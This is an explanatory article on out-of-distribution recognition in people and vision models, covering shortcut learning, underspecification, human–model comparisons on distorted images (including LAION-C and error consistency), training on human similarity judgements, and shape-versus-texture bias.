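# Out-of-distribution recognition in humans and machine learning models

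## Concepts, correlates and inputs outside the training distribution

Out-of-distribution recognition is the ability to identify something correctly when it appears in a form unlike the examples one learned from. A person who knows cats from ordinary life will usually recognise one in a woodcut, in fog or upside down. Machine learning models, which are programs that learn to label inputs from large sets of examples, have often failed on such pictures, commonly because they had learned something that merely accompanied cats in their examples. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) says that people robustly recognise concepts they have learned in unfamiliar inputs, while machine learning researchers began working on the problem only recently. The contrast has since weakened. By 2025 the best vision models matched or beat people on several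 tests where people used to do better, though accuracy alone does not show how a model reaches its answers.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A model's training distribution is the range of inputs from which its training examples were drawn, together with how often each kind of input occurs. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives the example of a training set of cat and dog images. The set covers particular breeds, backgrounds, poses and lighting, so a missing breed leaves a gap even though the set's overall subject is cats and dogs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind that never or almost never occurs in the training distribution.

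Inputs can depart from the training distribution in more than one way. Under a covariate shift, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes but P(Y | X), the probability of a label Y given an input X, does not. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with semantic shift, where inputs come from new classes that none of the model's labels fits. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) gives an example from driving, in which a model learns to recognise cars from pictures taken in sunshine. A car in snow is a covariate shift, and the model should still answer "car". If the model has no label for deer, a picture of one is a semantic shift and the model should decline to answer.

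Labeling the snowy car correctly is OOD recognition, while flagging the deer as unfamiliar is OOD detection. A system can be good at one without being good at the other. For example, a detector could flag every snowy road as unfamiliar but fail to find any of the cars on it.

It is hard to show that an input is outside the training distribution of a web-scale model, one trained on hundreds of millions of internet images or more, because few people can say what such a collection leaves out. *OODBench* (2026), a test for vision-language models, which take images and text together, compares its images with the training data of openly available models. It concludes, at 95% confidence, that the overlap is no more than 5% for at least 90% of those models. When a company keeps its training data private, the argument has to be indirect.

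### Snow and wolves

A concept is whatever a person or model uses to sort cases, including new ones, by the intended property. A correlate is a feature that tends to occur with that property in the training data but is not the property itself. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a correlate and fails when the correlate and the property no longer occur together.

The best-known illustration comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's individual predictions. The researchers picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of an image network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The researchers "trained this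 bad classifier intentionally" to find out whether people would notice. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong. After they also saw which parts of each picture had driven the prediction, 3 trusted it. The experiment is evidence about what people notice, but it doesn't estimate how often classifiers learn to rely on snow when the training photographs haven't been chosen to cause it.

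A shortcut can score higher in training than a rule that generalizes better. In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 wolves and 1,000 huskies, 95% of the wolves and 5% of the huskies stand on snow. The rule "snow means wolf" classifies 950 of each correctly and scores 95%. If the backgrounds are swapped, so that 5% of the wolves and 95% of the huskies stand on snow, the same rule gets only 50 of each right and scores 5%, far below chance. A rule based on the animal itself, with a 10% error rate, would score 90% on both sets. Someone choosing by training score would pick the snow rule for its five-point advantage, even though it scores 85 points lower than the other rule after the swap.

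If X is the whole picture, the swap is a covariate shift, because a picture of a husky on snow has the same label before and after it. But the relation between snow alone and the label has reversed. In training, 95 of every 100 snowy pictures showed a wolf, and after the swap only 5 do.

Examples of shortcut learning that nobody built on purpose are easy to find. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected them from several fields and proposed that they share one cause. Image networks missed cows on a beach because most cows in their training pictures stood on grass. A pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from elsewhere. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible in the image, and relied heavily on each hospital's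 pneumonia rate. The paper also includes an anecdote about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. On this account, shortcuts arise when the training data contain a feature that tends to occur with a class, such as grass behind cows, and the learner uses any feature that separates the classes well enough.

Larger datasets still give models opportunities to learn spurious correlations. *SPELUNKA* (October 2026) described vision-language models as prone to them, and finding the correlations nobody has thought to look for remains an unsolved problem.

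### Why more data of the same kind cannot decide

The argument behind these examples is that training data can underdetermine which rule a network learns. A toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows this simply. A network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are smaller and always in the other two corners. At least three rules therefore classify every training picture correctly: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by location.

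Suppose a tester makes ten thousand new pictures by the same procedure. The stars are still in their corners and the moons are still smaller, so the three rules agree on these pictures too. Each rule would produce a perfect score, so a perfect score doesn't show which one the network uses. Whatever favours one rule over another must come from outside this data. In the experiment, a small, fully connected network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other corners.

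When wolves and snow match at 95%, the data contain a little of the missing information. The animal and the background point to different answers in 100 of the 2,000 pictures, so a perfect animal rule would score five points higher than a background rule. Real features are seldom perfect predictors, and using the correlate as well can then improve accuracy. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspect lesions. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, possibly based on things no photograph shows, so the most accurate rule on that data had to use them. The paper distinguishes this from underspecification, in which several rules score equally well and the training procedure returns one of them arbitrarily.

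To measure how much chance affects a network's performance, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image network, on the labelled photographs in ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed that sets a network's starting values. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its pixelated one. A larger model trained on 300 million images did much better on the pixelated pictures, averaging 55.5%, but its copies also varied several times more on them than on the ordinary test. Both models date from 2020 or earlier, which may affect the size of the variation but does not affect the argument.

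The same paper finds the problem in epidemic forecasting, which doesn't involve images. Early in an outbreak, while almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the length of an infection. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten-day infections and a rate of 1.2 a day with one-day infections both give growth of 0.2 a day. The early counts therefore fit both, but under the standard equations the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 1.5%.

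When a concept and its correlate fit the training data equally well, data in which they don't occur together, such as images of wolves on grass or stars in every corner, can distinguish them. Passing one such test doesn't prove that a model has learned the concept, since it may pass by luck, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns. A learner's built-in preferences, called its inductive bias, can also determine which of the two it learns. These preferences come from the network's architecture, its training examples, the error measure it minimises and the procedure that adjusts it. Training methods that work against a known correlate change one or more of these. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons. Some preference is unavoidable. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method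 beats another on unseen cases when results are averaged over every possible distribution of data.

The third resource is a person who understands the distinction the classifier is supposed to make. *Why Should I Trust You?* tested this with a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts, partly by using header lines and authors' names. A version trained on posts with many of those clues removed scored 88.6%. On web pages about the same two subjects, the first classifier scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so choosing by held-out score would have meant choosing the worse classifier. The researchers then showed crowd workers with no training in machine learning the words that weighed most in the first classifier's decisions and asked which ones to delete. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the resulting classifiers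 did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

People need a tie-breaker as much as machines do. Ilievski and colleagues attribute the human one to evolution, experience or both. *Rethinking supervised learning* (Hernandez-Garcia, 2020) compares evolution to a pre-trained model, which has learned from other data before starting its present task. It adds that children see objects move and turn slowly, can touch and hear them, and have parents who point at them and name them. Nativists and empiricists have long disputed how much is inborn. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* narrows the dispute somewhat by finding that children's ability to recognise objects in distorted pictures is essentially in place by the age of five.

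### Performance and competence

The snow classifier's 95% measures its performance, which is how well a system scores on a test. Competence is the general ability that the test is meant to measure. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction into linguistics in 1965, and Milliere and Rathkopf (2026) apply it to today's language models. A system that relies on a shortcut can perform well without having the competence. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) drew attention to the opposite error, in which a system has an ability that the test keeps it from showing. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Their poor hand control hides what they know. A fairer test can also confirm a difference in competence. Researchers who suspected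 that chimpanzees merely lacked the vocal tract for speech taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead, but he never acquired its grammar.

Firestone calls for the same care with machines and lists three ways to apply it, each with an example where doing so changed a conclusion.

The first approach is to give machines the same limits as people. Alterations to a photograph that are too faint for people to see can make a network call a cat a dog, and many researchers took this as proof that networks see very differently from people. Elsayed and colleagues passed images through a model of the human retina before feeding them to the networks, then looked for alterations that still fooled the networks. These alterations had visibly doglike features, and people who saw the pictures briefly also answered "dog".

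Another approach is to give people the same limits as machines. Networks had confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", but they had no way to answer "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, their choices matched the networks' more often than chance would predict. Exceeding chance is a low standard, but the result makes the networks' answers look less bizarre.

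The last condition is to fit the task to each kind of subject, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and adults with money. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply when the patch is below a critical size. Networks' accuracy had seemed to decline gradually, but when Funke and colleagues chose the patches by testing networks instead of people, it dropped sharply too. Networks still needed different patches from people, so some difference remained in the features the two rely on.

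One difference between people and networks remained after all three checks. The convolutional networks of the time could barely learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. Firestone limited this conclusion to those networks.

More recently, in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the same puzzles as text and as images. Accuracy overstated the models' grasp of the intended ideas on the text puzzles and understated it on the image puzzles. Researchers who compare people with models therefore look beyond scores to measures such as error consistency, which measures whether the two err on the same items more often than their accuracies alone would predict. The human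 baseline also needs scrutiny, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", Cameron Buckner's word for scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability.

### What is unfamiliar to a person

All of this assumes that the same picture can be out of distribution for both humans and models. At least in principle, one can check this for a model by searching its training data, but nobody has a comparable record of everything a person has seen.

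Hernandez-Garcia uses the gap to question whether people generalise out of distribution at all. People are poor at recognising upside-down faces, even though only the orientation has changed, plausibly because they rarely see faces that way. They can learn to recognise invented objects called Greebles from new viewpoints, but only after much practice. If millions of years of evolution also count as training, much of what seems to go beyond the training data may not. The argument is weaker for woodcuts than for faces, because woodcuts cannot have been part of that evolutionary training.

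Practice trials also make it harder to tell what is new to human participants. *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021) notes that participants in a large 2021 comparison of people and models on distorted photographs first completed 320 practice trials with feedback. The material was therefore not wholly new to them. With animals, researchers can have a complete record of what the subjects have seen. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, drew on an experiment in which researchers hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in chambers, controlling every object the chicks saw.

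*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) defines OOD for people by how much a distortion affects their accuracy, which requires no record of what they have seen before. The paper takes people's accuracy p on distorted and on undistorted pictures, converts each to log(p / (1 − p)), subtracts the undistorted average from the distorted one, and divides by the spread of the undistorted scores. A more negative result counts as further out of distribution. On existing data, the scores fell into four groups, labelled reference, near, far and extreme, and people do no better than guessing in the extreme group.

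This definition puts blur, noise and low contrast on one scale, which helps in comparing people with models at equal difficulty. But difficulty is not the same as unfamiliarity. Thick fog is familiar but hard to see through, while a drawing in a style the viewer has never seen may be easy to recognise. Under this definition, people also cannot be fully accurate on inputs far outside their distribution, because any input they recognise as easily as an ordinary photograph counts as in distribution, however strange it is.

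## Distorted photographs and the shrinking human lead

Distorted photographs are a convenient test of OOD recognition because an experimenter can blur a picture by different amounts and see at what point people and models stop recognising it. Researchers at the University of Tübingen have run versions of one such experiment since 2018. People did much better than models in the first version but not in the latest.

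### Networks that learned one kind of noise

In the 2018 version, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues asked people and networks to sort pictures into 16 everyday classes such as dog, chair and truck. The networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include over a hundred breeds of dog, whereas a person would just say "dog". The team therefore grouped the ImageNet classes under the 16 everyday names and added up a network's probabilities within each group. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

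People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask. The short exposure and the mask were meant to limit how much the brain's feedback connections could help, because the networks process a picture in a single forward pass.

Twelve experiments, most with five or six participants, produced 82,880 trials. Three convolutional networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152) did about as well as people when the pictures were in greyscale or false colours. People did better on the other ten distortions, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for blur, rotation and random noise. As the pictures got worse, people kept using all 16 answers about equally often, but ResNet-152 labelled almost every very noisy picture "bottle".

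The team then trained new networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on a single distortion consistently beat people on that distortion, so the architecture could handle noise, but the skill barely transferred to other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel's brightness by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other. Training on eight kinds of picture at once didn't solve this. When the team left one of the two noise types out of the training, accuracy on it was only 11 to 14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it directly.

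Nobody can train a network on every possible distortion, so this result suggested that adding distortions to the training data would never be enough. People seemed to have a more general ability. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of someone who has never been in a shower of confetti but can still recognise things at a carnival parade. People have seen plenty of rain, snow and fog, but many of the exact manipulations in the experiment were new to them.

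### Larger training sets

In 2021, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues published a much larger version of the study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, with 85,120 trials from 90 people and tests of 52 models. They kept the 16 classes, the 200-millisecond exposure and the twelve earlier distortions, and added sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes. This time several people saw the same pictures, so the team could compare mistakes picture by picture.

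The models differed in architecture, training objective and training set size, which ranged from about a million images to about a billion. Training set size had the largest effect. Standard convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images were far more accurate than the same kinds of network trained on ImageNet, which has about one million. The best vision transformer, a design that cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another, exceeded average human accuracy across the 17 datasets after training on 14 million images. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images, beat people by a wide margin.

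Other ideas that had looked promising helped less. Self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled images, were about as vulnerable to distortion as ordinary ones. One such method, SimCLR, did well on several distortions, but an ordinary network did equally well when the researchers altered its training pictures in the same way as SimCLR's. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to small changes designed to fool it, made networks more vulnerable to many of the distortions. Rotating pictures by 90 degrees halved these networks' accuracy.

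People might have scored higher if they had seen each picture for longer than 200 milliseconds. The pictures were also more familiar to some models than to others. OpenAI trained the model CLIP to match 400 million internet images with their captions, and the researchers thought those images probably included many greyscale and low-contrast pictures but few with the stranger manipulations.

### Error consistency

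Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on quite different pictures. Simply counting how often they are both right or both wrong is misleading, because accurate observers agree most of the time whatever their methods. Error consistency corrects for this. It is usually written as the Greek letter kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both observers are right about a picture or both are wrong. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were independent.

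Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 pictures right. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. They then share 10 of their 20 errors, compared with the 4 expected by chance. A kappa of 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same pictures, and a kappa of 0 that their errors overlapped no more than chance predicts. Two observers who are each 95% accurate would agree on 90% of pictures even if they had no errors in common, but their kappa would be slightly below zero.

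By this measure, the 2021 models were still unlike people. Averaged over all the datasets, people's errors were more consistent with one another's than with any model's. Noisy Student had the highest accuracy but one of the lower error consistencies. CLIP had the highest error consistency of any model, and Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why. The number of training images couldn't explain it, given Noisy Student's result. Better labels were an unlikely explanation for CLIP's robustness, since training a standard network on labels produced by CLIP didn't make it more robust. A standard convolutional network trained with CLIP's objective did poorly on the distorted pictures, so the objective seemed to help only with a suitable architecture.

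The average also hid differences between datasets. People were still more robust than models on five of them (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and pictures with conflicting shape and texture), and there, more accurate models made more human-like errors. Models had overtaken people on the other twelve, where more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

The models did agree with one another, even when their designs were very different. The researchers suspected that models trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts. In support, they found that two copies of one network trained on different datasets shared fewer errors than two different networks trained on the same dataset.

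### LAION-C

ImageNet-C, the standard test of robustness to distortion, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs at five strengths (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). These distortions were new to networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. But web-scale training sets such as LAION-400M, with about 400 million captioned images, contain many blurred, grainy and badly compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found matches for ImageNet-C's distortions in LAION-400M by searching for the distortions' names. A high score on ImageNet-C therefore no longer shows that a model can handle new distortions, because the model may have seen the same ones many times in training.

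Their replacement, also called LAION-C, uses six distortions chosen to be so artificial that even the web would rarely contain them:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of a similar average colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- **Glitched** shifts blocks of the picture sideways and pulls its colour channels apart.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.
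- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches cut from other photographs.

Each distortion comes in five strengths. At the strongest, either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could do no better than guess. The full set has 131,040 images in 16 classes. About half of the classes, such as fish and fruit, were not in the 2018 experiment.

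There is reasonable evidence that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, which compares features a network extracts from them, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION and ImageNet-C about 40. Models also found LAION-C much harder, which the team counts as further evidence, though a picture can be hard without being unfamiliar. These results don't prove that the distortions are absent from every model's training data.

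The human scores come from 11,400 trials with 19 students. The students had more time than participants in the earlier experiments: 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and another 2 seconds to answer. They could also earn a bonus for accuracy. Their practice pictures had different distortions from the test pictures, so they could not get used to the test distortions beforehand. The team compared the students with 58 vision models and two general vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

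The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. The best model varies by row. The last column gives the accuracy of ViT-H, a large vision transformer, after extra training on the six distortions.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ViT-H after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 93.6 |
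| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 67.4 |

The best models were roughly level with the best person on the first three distortions and far ahead on the other three. People still beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. Across all six distortions, the top model, EVA-G, scored 67.5%, the best person 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, the kind of network that people outperformed in 2018, scored 19.9%.

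The extra training was a control to check whether scores were low because the distortions had destroyed the information needed to identify the object. The team applied the same distortions to more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs and trained ViT-H on them. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so much of the information was still there. Li and colleagues do not recommend this as a way of making models robust, and they think the retrained model probably relied on cues that people don't use. This result repeats the 2018 finding that a network can beat people on a distortion it has trained on. The size of the gains suggests that ViT-H had not learned to handle these distortions from its original two billion training images.

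A high score on the covered pictures may not reflect better recognition of the object. At the strongest setting, stickers hide about 92% of the object on average, yet some models still gave the right answer, probably from bits of background. This shortcut resembles using snow to identify wolves, but it works here because the backgrounds are the usual ones. Other models made mistakes that seem odd to a person. Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook a fish in a mild mosaic for a dog and cited its head and front legs. GPT-4o typically erred on the sticker pictures by naming what was on the stickers.

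Recognising a distorted object is also a different skill from identifying the distortion. In *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026) asked 18 vision-language models to pick the type and severity of a distortion from four options. The best model scored 61.9%, compared with an average of 60.2% for three people with imaging experience and 65.7% for their majority vote.

### How different are the errors?

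On LAION-C, error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models on older pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people. They describe the best models as using several strategies at once, so a distortion that removes one cue no longer makes them fail. On this view, higher scores on such tests once indicated progress towards human-like vision but now indicate movement away from it.

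The low kappas do support a difference, but they are low partly because of the accuracy gap. If one observer is much better than the other, it must be right about many pictures that the other gets wrong, so kappa cannot get near 1. On the luminance checkerboard, EVA-G scored 97.2% and the average person 53.1%. Even if people had also missed every picture that EVA-G missed, kappa would be only about 0.06. A low kappa on that distortion would therefore be little evidence about how either of them recognises objects. The range for LAION-C as a whole is more informative, since the overall scores are closer together.

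The experiment also lacks a human benchmark for kappa. Each participant saw a different set of pictures, so each picture has only one human answer, and we can't calculate how consistently people agree. Without that figure, it is hard to judge whether a kappa of 0.4 is low.

The 2021 data include several people's answers to the same pictures. Xu and colleagues used them in a 2026 study that grades distortions by how much they lower human accuracy. The team tested 31 models on 14 of the 17 datasets and excluded distortions so severe that people were guessing, because agreement between guessers is uninformative. They measured error consistency and how often two observers who both got a picture wrong gave the same wrong answer. They then divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another.

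On mild distortions, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers did, even though the transformers were often at least as accurate. On severe distortions, the transformers' errors were more human-like, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero for strong blur and noise. Vision-language models did well at both levels. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

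One explanation the team offers is that mild distortions leave much of an object's texture intact. Convolutional networks rely heavily on texture. When texture and shape indicate the same class, the networks can fail on the same pictures as people while using different features. Severe distortions remove the fine detail and expose the difference. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Most of the convolutional networks and transformers were trained on ImageNet, while the vision-language models had much larger training sets, so their advantage might come from the captions, the extra images or both.

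People's errors also changed with difficulty. On mildly distorted pictures, people tended to fail on the same items and often gave the same wrong answer. On severely distorted pictures, errors depended more on the individual. The classes people confused also depended more on a distortion's difficulty than on its type. A study that averages over all strengths of blur, or compares mild blur with heavy noise, can therefore make a difference in difficulty look like a difference between people and models.

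### More data as a remedy

Larger training sets narrowed the accuracy gap more than anything else did in the 2021 comparison. They might have helped models generalise, or might simply have included pictures like those in the test.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tried to separate these explanations. One of their tests was ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. About 3.1% of the drawings had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Similarity clearly mattered, since CLIP recognised up to 69% of the drawings that had a duplicate in its training data but only 35% of those with no close match.

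That correlation doesn't show how much of CLIP's overall success depends on close matches, so the team removed them and trained the model again. For each test drawing, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the drawing. This left a training set far larger than ImageNet but with no picture closer to a test drawing than ImageNet's closest. They measured similarity by comparing the lists of numbers a trained CLIP model uses to represent each image, which captures both content and style.

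The procedure removed about 8.3 million of 201 million images, and CLIP's accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to get about 14% on the drawings. Close matches therefore accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's roughly 36-point lead, and most of the lead had some other source.

But the team had deleted only the drawings most like each test drawing. When they tested a drawing of a dog, drawings of cats, chairs and other things could stay in the training set. A follow-up from the same group, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), set a stricter test by training CLIP only on natural photographs, with no sketches, paintings or other renditions. CLIP's accuracy on renditions then fell substantially, whatever the size of the training set. Replacing 13 or 16 million of the photographs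 with renditions greatly improved accuracy on renditions and hardly changed accuracy on photographs.

The two results are consistent if CLIP can combine what it learns from photographs of dogs with what it learns from drawings of other things, and so recognise a drawing of a dog. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility but left it open. This would be real and useful generalisation, but it would still require many drawings in the training data. A model trained on few drawings of any kind is more like the 2018 networks when tested on an unfamiliar type of noise.

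On LAION-C, large models recognised many objects through distortions they had probably never seen, which is some evidence that their performance doesn't depend only on having trained on similar distortions. The results also weaken the case that the size of the training set alone explains performance. The two highest-scoring models, EVA-G and EVA02-L, were first trained on about 30 and 38 million images. ViT-H, first trained on two billion, scored ten points lower than EVA-G. The EVA models had learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may help when shapes or stickers cover an object, but they didn't test this by comparing models that differed only in training method.

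### Training on human judgements of similarity

More data can improve a model's accuracy without making it group objects as people do. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared networks with human judgements of which objects are alike. Larger ImageNet models classified pictures more accurately but did not consistently match the human judgements better. The training objective affected this match more than the network's size or architecture did.

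Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used such judgements for training. They argue that vision models handle fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog, better than broad ones, such as between animals and plants. One standard model represented pictures of lizards as similar to pictures of some plants and fruits because they shared colours, textures or backgrounds, whereas a person would group lizards with other animals.

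The method starts from an existing dataset called THINGS, in which 12,340 people had looked at sets of three objects and picked the odd one out. It contains 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects. Collecting enough answers to train a large model directly would have been very expensive, so the team worked in stages:

1. They took a trained vision model as a "teacher" and adjusted its representations to predict the human answers. If the model represents a picture as a list of numbers x, the adjusted version is Wx + b, where the matrix W and the vector b are learned from the human data. An added penalty kept W from disturbing the model's existing knowledge of which pictures are close neighbours.
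2. They fitted the teacher to estimates of how uncertain people were, as well as to the choices themselves. A set that divides people evenly should also leave the teacher undecided.
3. They used the teacher to sort ImageNet's pictures into 500 clusters, then drew ten million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For every set, the teacher estimated how likely people would be to choose each picture as the odd one out.
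4. They trained other vision models to reproduce those probabilities. The resulting dataset and method are called AligNet.

The gains were largest for broad distinctions. The team collected new human answers to sets of three images from clearly different categories, where random choice would match the majority answer a third of the time. Models matched it in 36% to 57% of cases before the training and 66% to 69% afterwards, above the 62% agreement among people. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. Before the training, it had little or no correlation with how long people took to answer these sets, and afterwards the correlation was about 0.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general vision-language models, did about as well as the better vision models had before the training.

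A further check suggests that the change went beyond imitating the test format. The preprint *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) compared an AligNet model with a control model that began from the same network but lacked the human alignment. People rated how similar in meaning the images were in each of the 200 pairs on which the two models disagreed most. They consistently gave higher ratings to the pairs that AligNet had placed closer together. The control model had relied more on superficial similarities of style.

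The training also improved recognition. When models had one labelled example of each class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy also rose on all four BREEDS tests, in which models are trained on some subtypes of a category and tested on others. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because they mislead networks, every model improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains were comparable to those of methods designed for robustness, although AligNet was not designed for that purpose.

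Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their models treat similarity as fixed, but people's judgements depend on context. A person may group a whale with a shark for one purpose and with a cow for another. Judgements can also vary between individuals and cultures, and a single teacher model averages out these differences. People are sometimes inconsistent or wrong, so matching them perfectly may not be desirable in a technical system. The evidence for distorted photographs is still indirect, because BREEDS and ImageNet-A measure accuracy on undistorted ones. Improvements on these benchmarks do not establish that an AligNet model would fail on the same blurred or noisy pictures as a person.

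## Conflicting textures and broken outlines

In an ordinary photograph, a cat's shape, fur and colour all indicate the same class. Experimenters can separate these cues by giving an object the surface of something else, or by removing all but pieces of its outline. With both methods, people differed greatly from most of the networks tested, but some newer models came much closer. It is less clear whether relying on shape means a model has learned the concept.

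### A cat with an elephant's skin

In 2018, many researchers thought convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Some results suggested they rely on texture instead. For example, networks that could use only small patches of a picture, and so had no information about how the parts fit together, did surprisingly well on ImageNet.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks recognise objects mainly by shape or by texture. They began with silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture. Networks recognised these much less often than people did. But such pictures also look unlike the photographs the networks were trained on, so the missing texture may not have caused the failures.

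The team therefore made cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture belong to different classes. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat's outline an elephant's skin, for example. They used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures. For objects without a distinctive surface, the texture was many of them side by side, such as a crowd of bottles. All four networks in the study could recognise every source picture.

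Ten people and the four networks then sorted 1,280 mixed images into 16 everyday classes. The instructions told people that there was "no right or wrong answer". Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The calculation excludes answers that name neither class, such as "truck" for the elephant-skinned cat, and the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same class.

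People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, scored 17.2% (VGG-16), 22.1% (ResNet-50), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet). Ten other people were told to ignore the shape and name the texture, but they still often chose the shape.

### Training on restyled pictures

To find out whether the preference for texture came from the architecture or the training data, Geirhos and colleagues rendered every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, a cat might have the brushwork of a seascape, so texture no longer predicts the class. Restyling removed much of the information in small patches. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% of restyled ones, even after training on them. An unrestricted ResNet-50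 dropped much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

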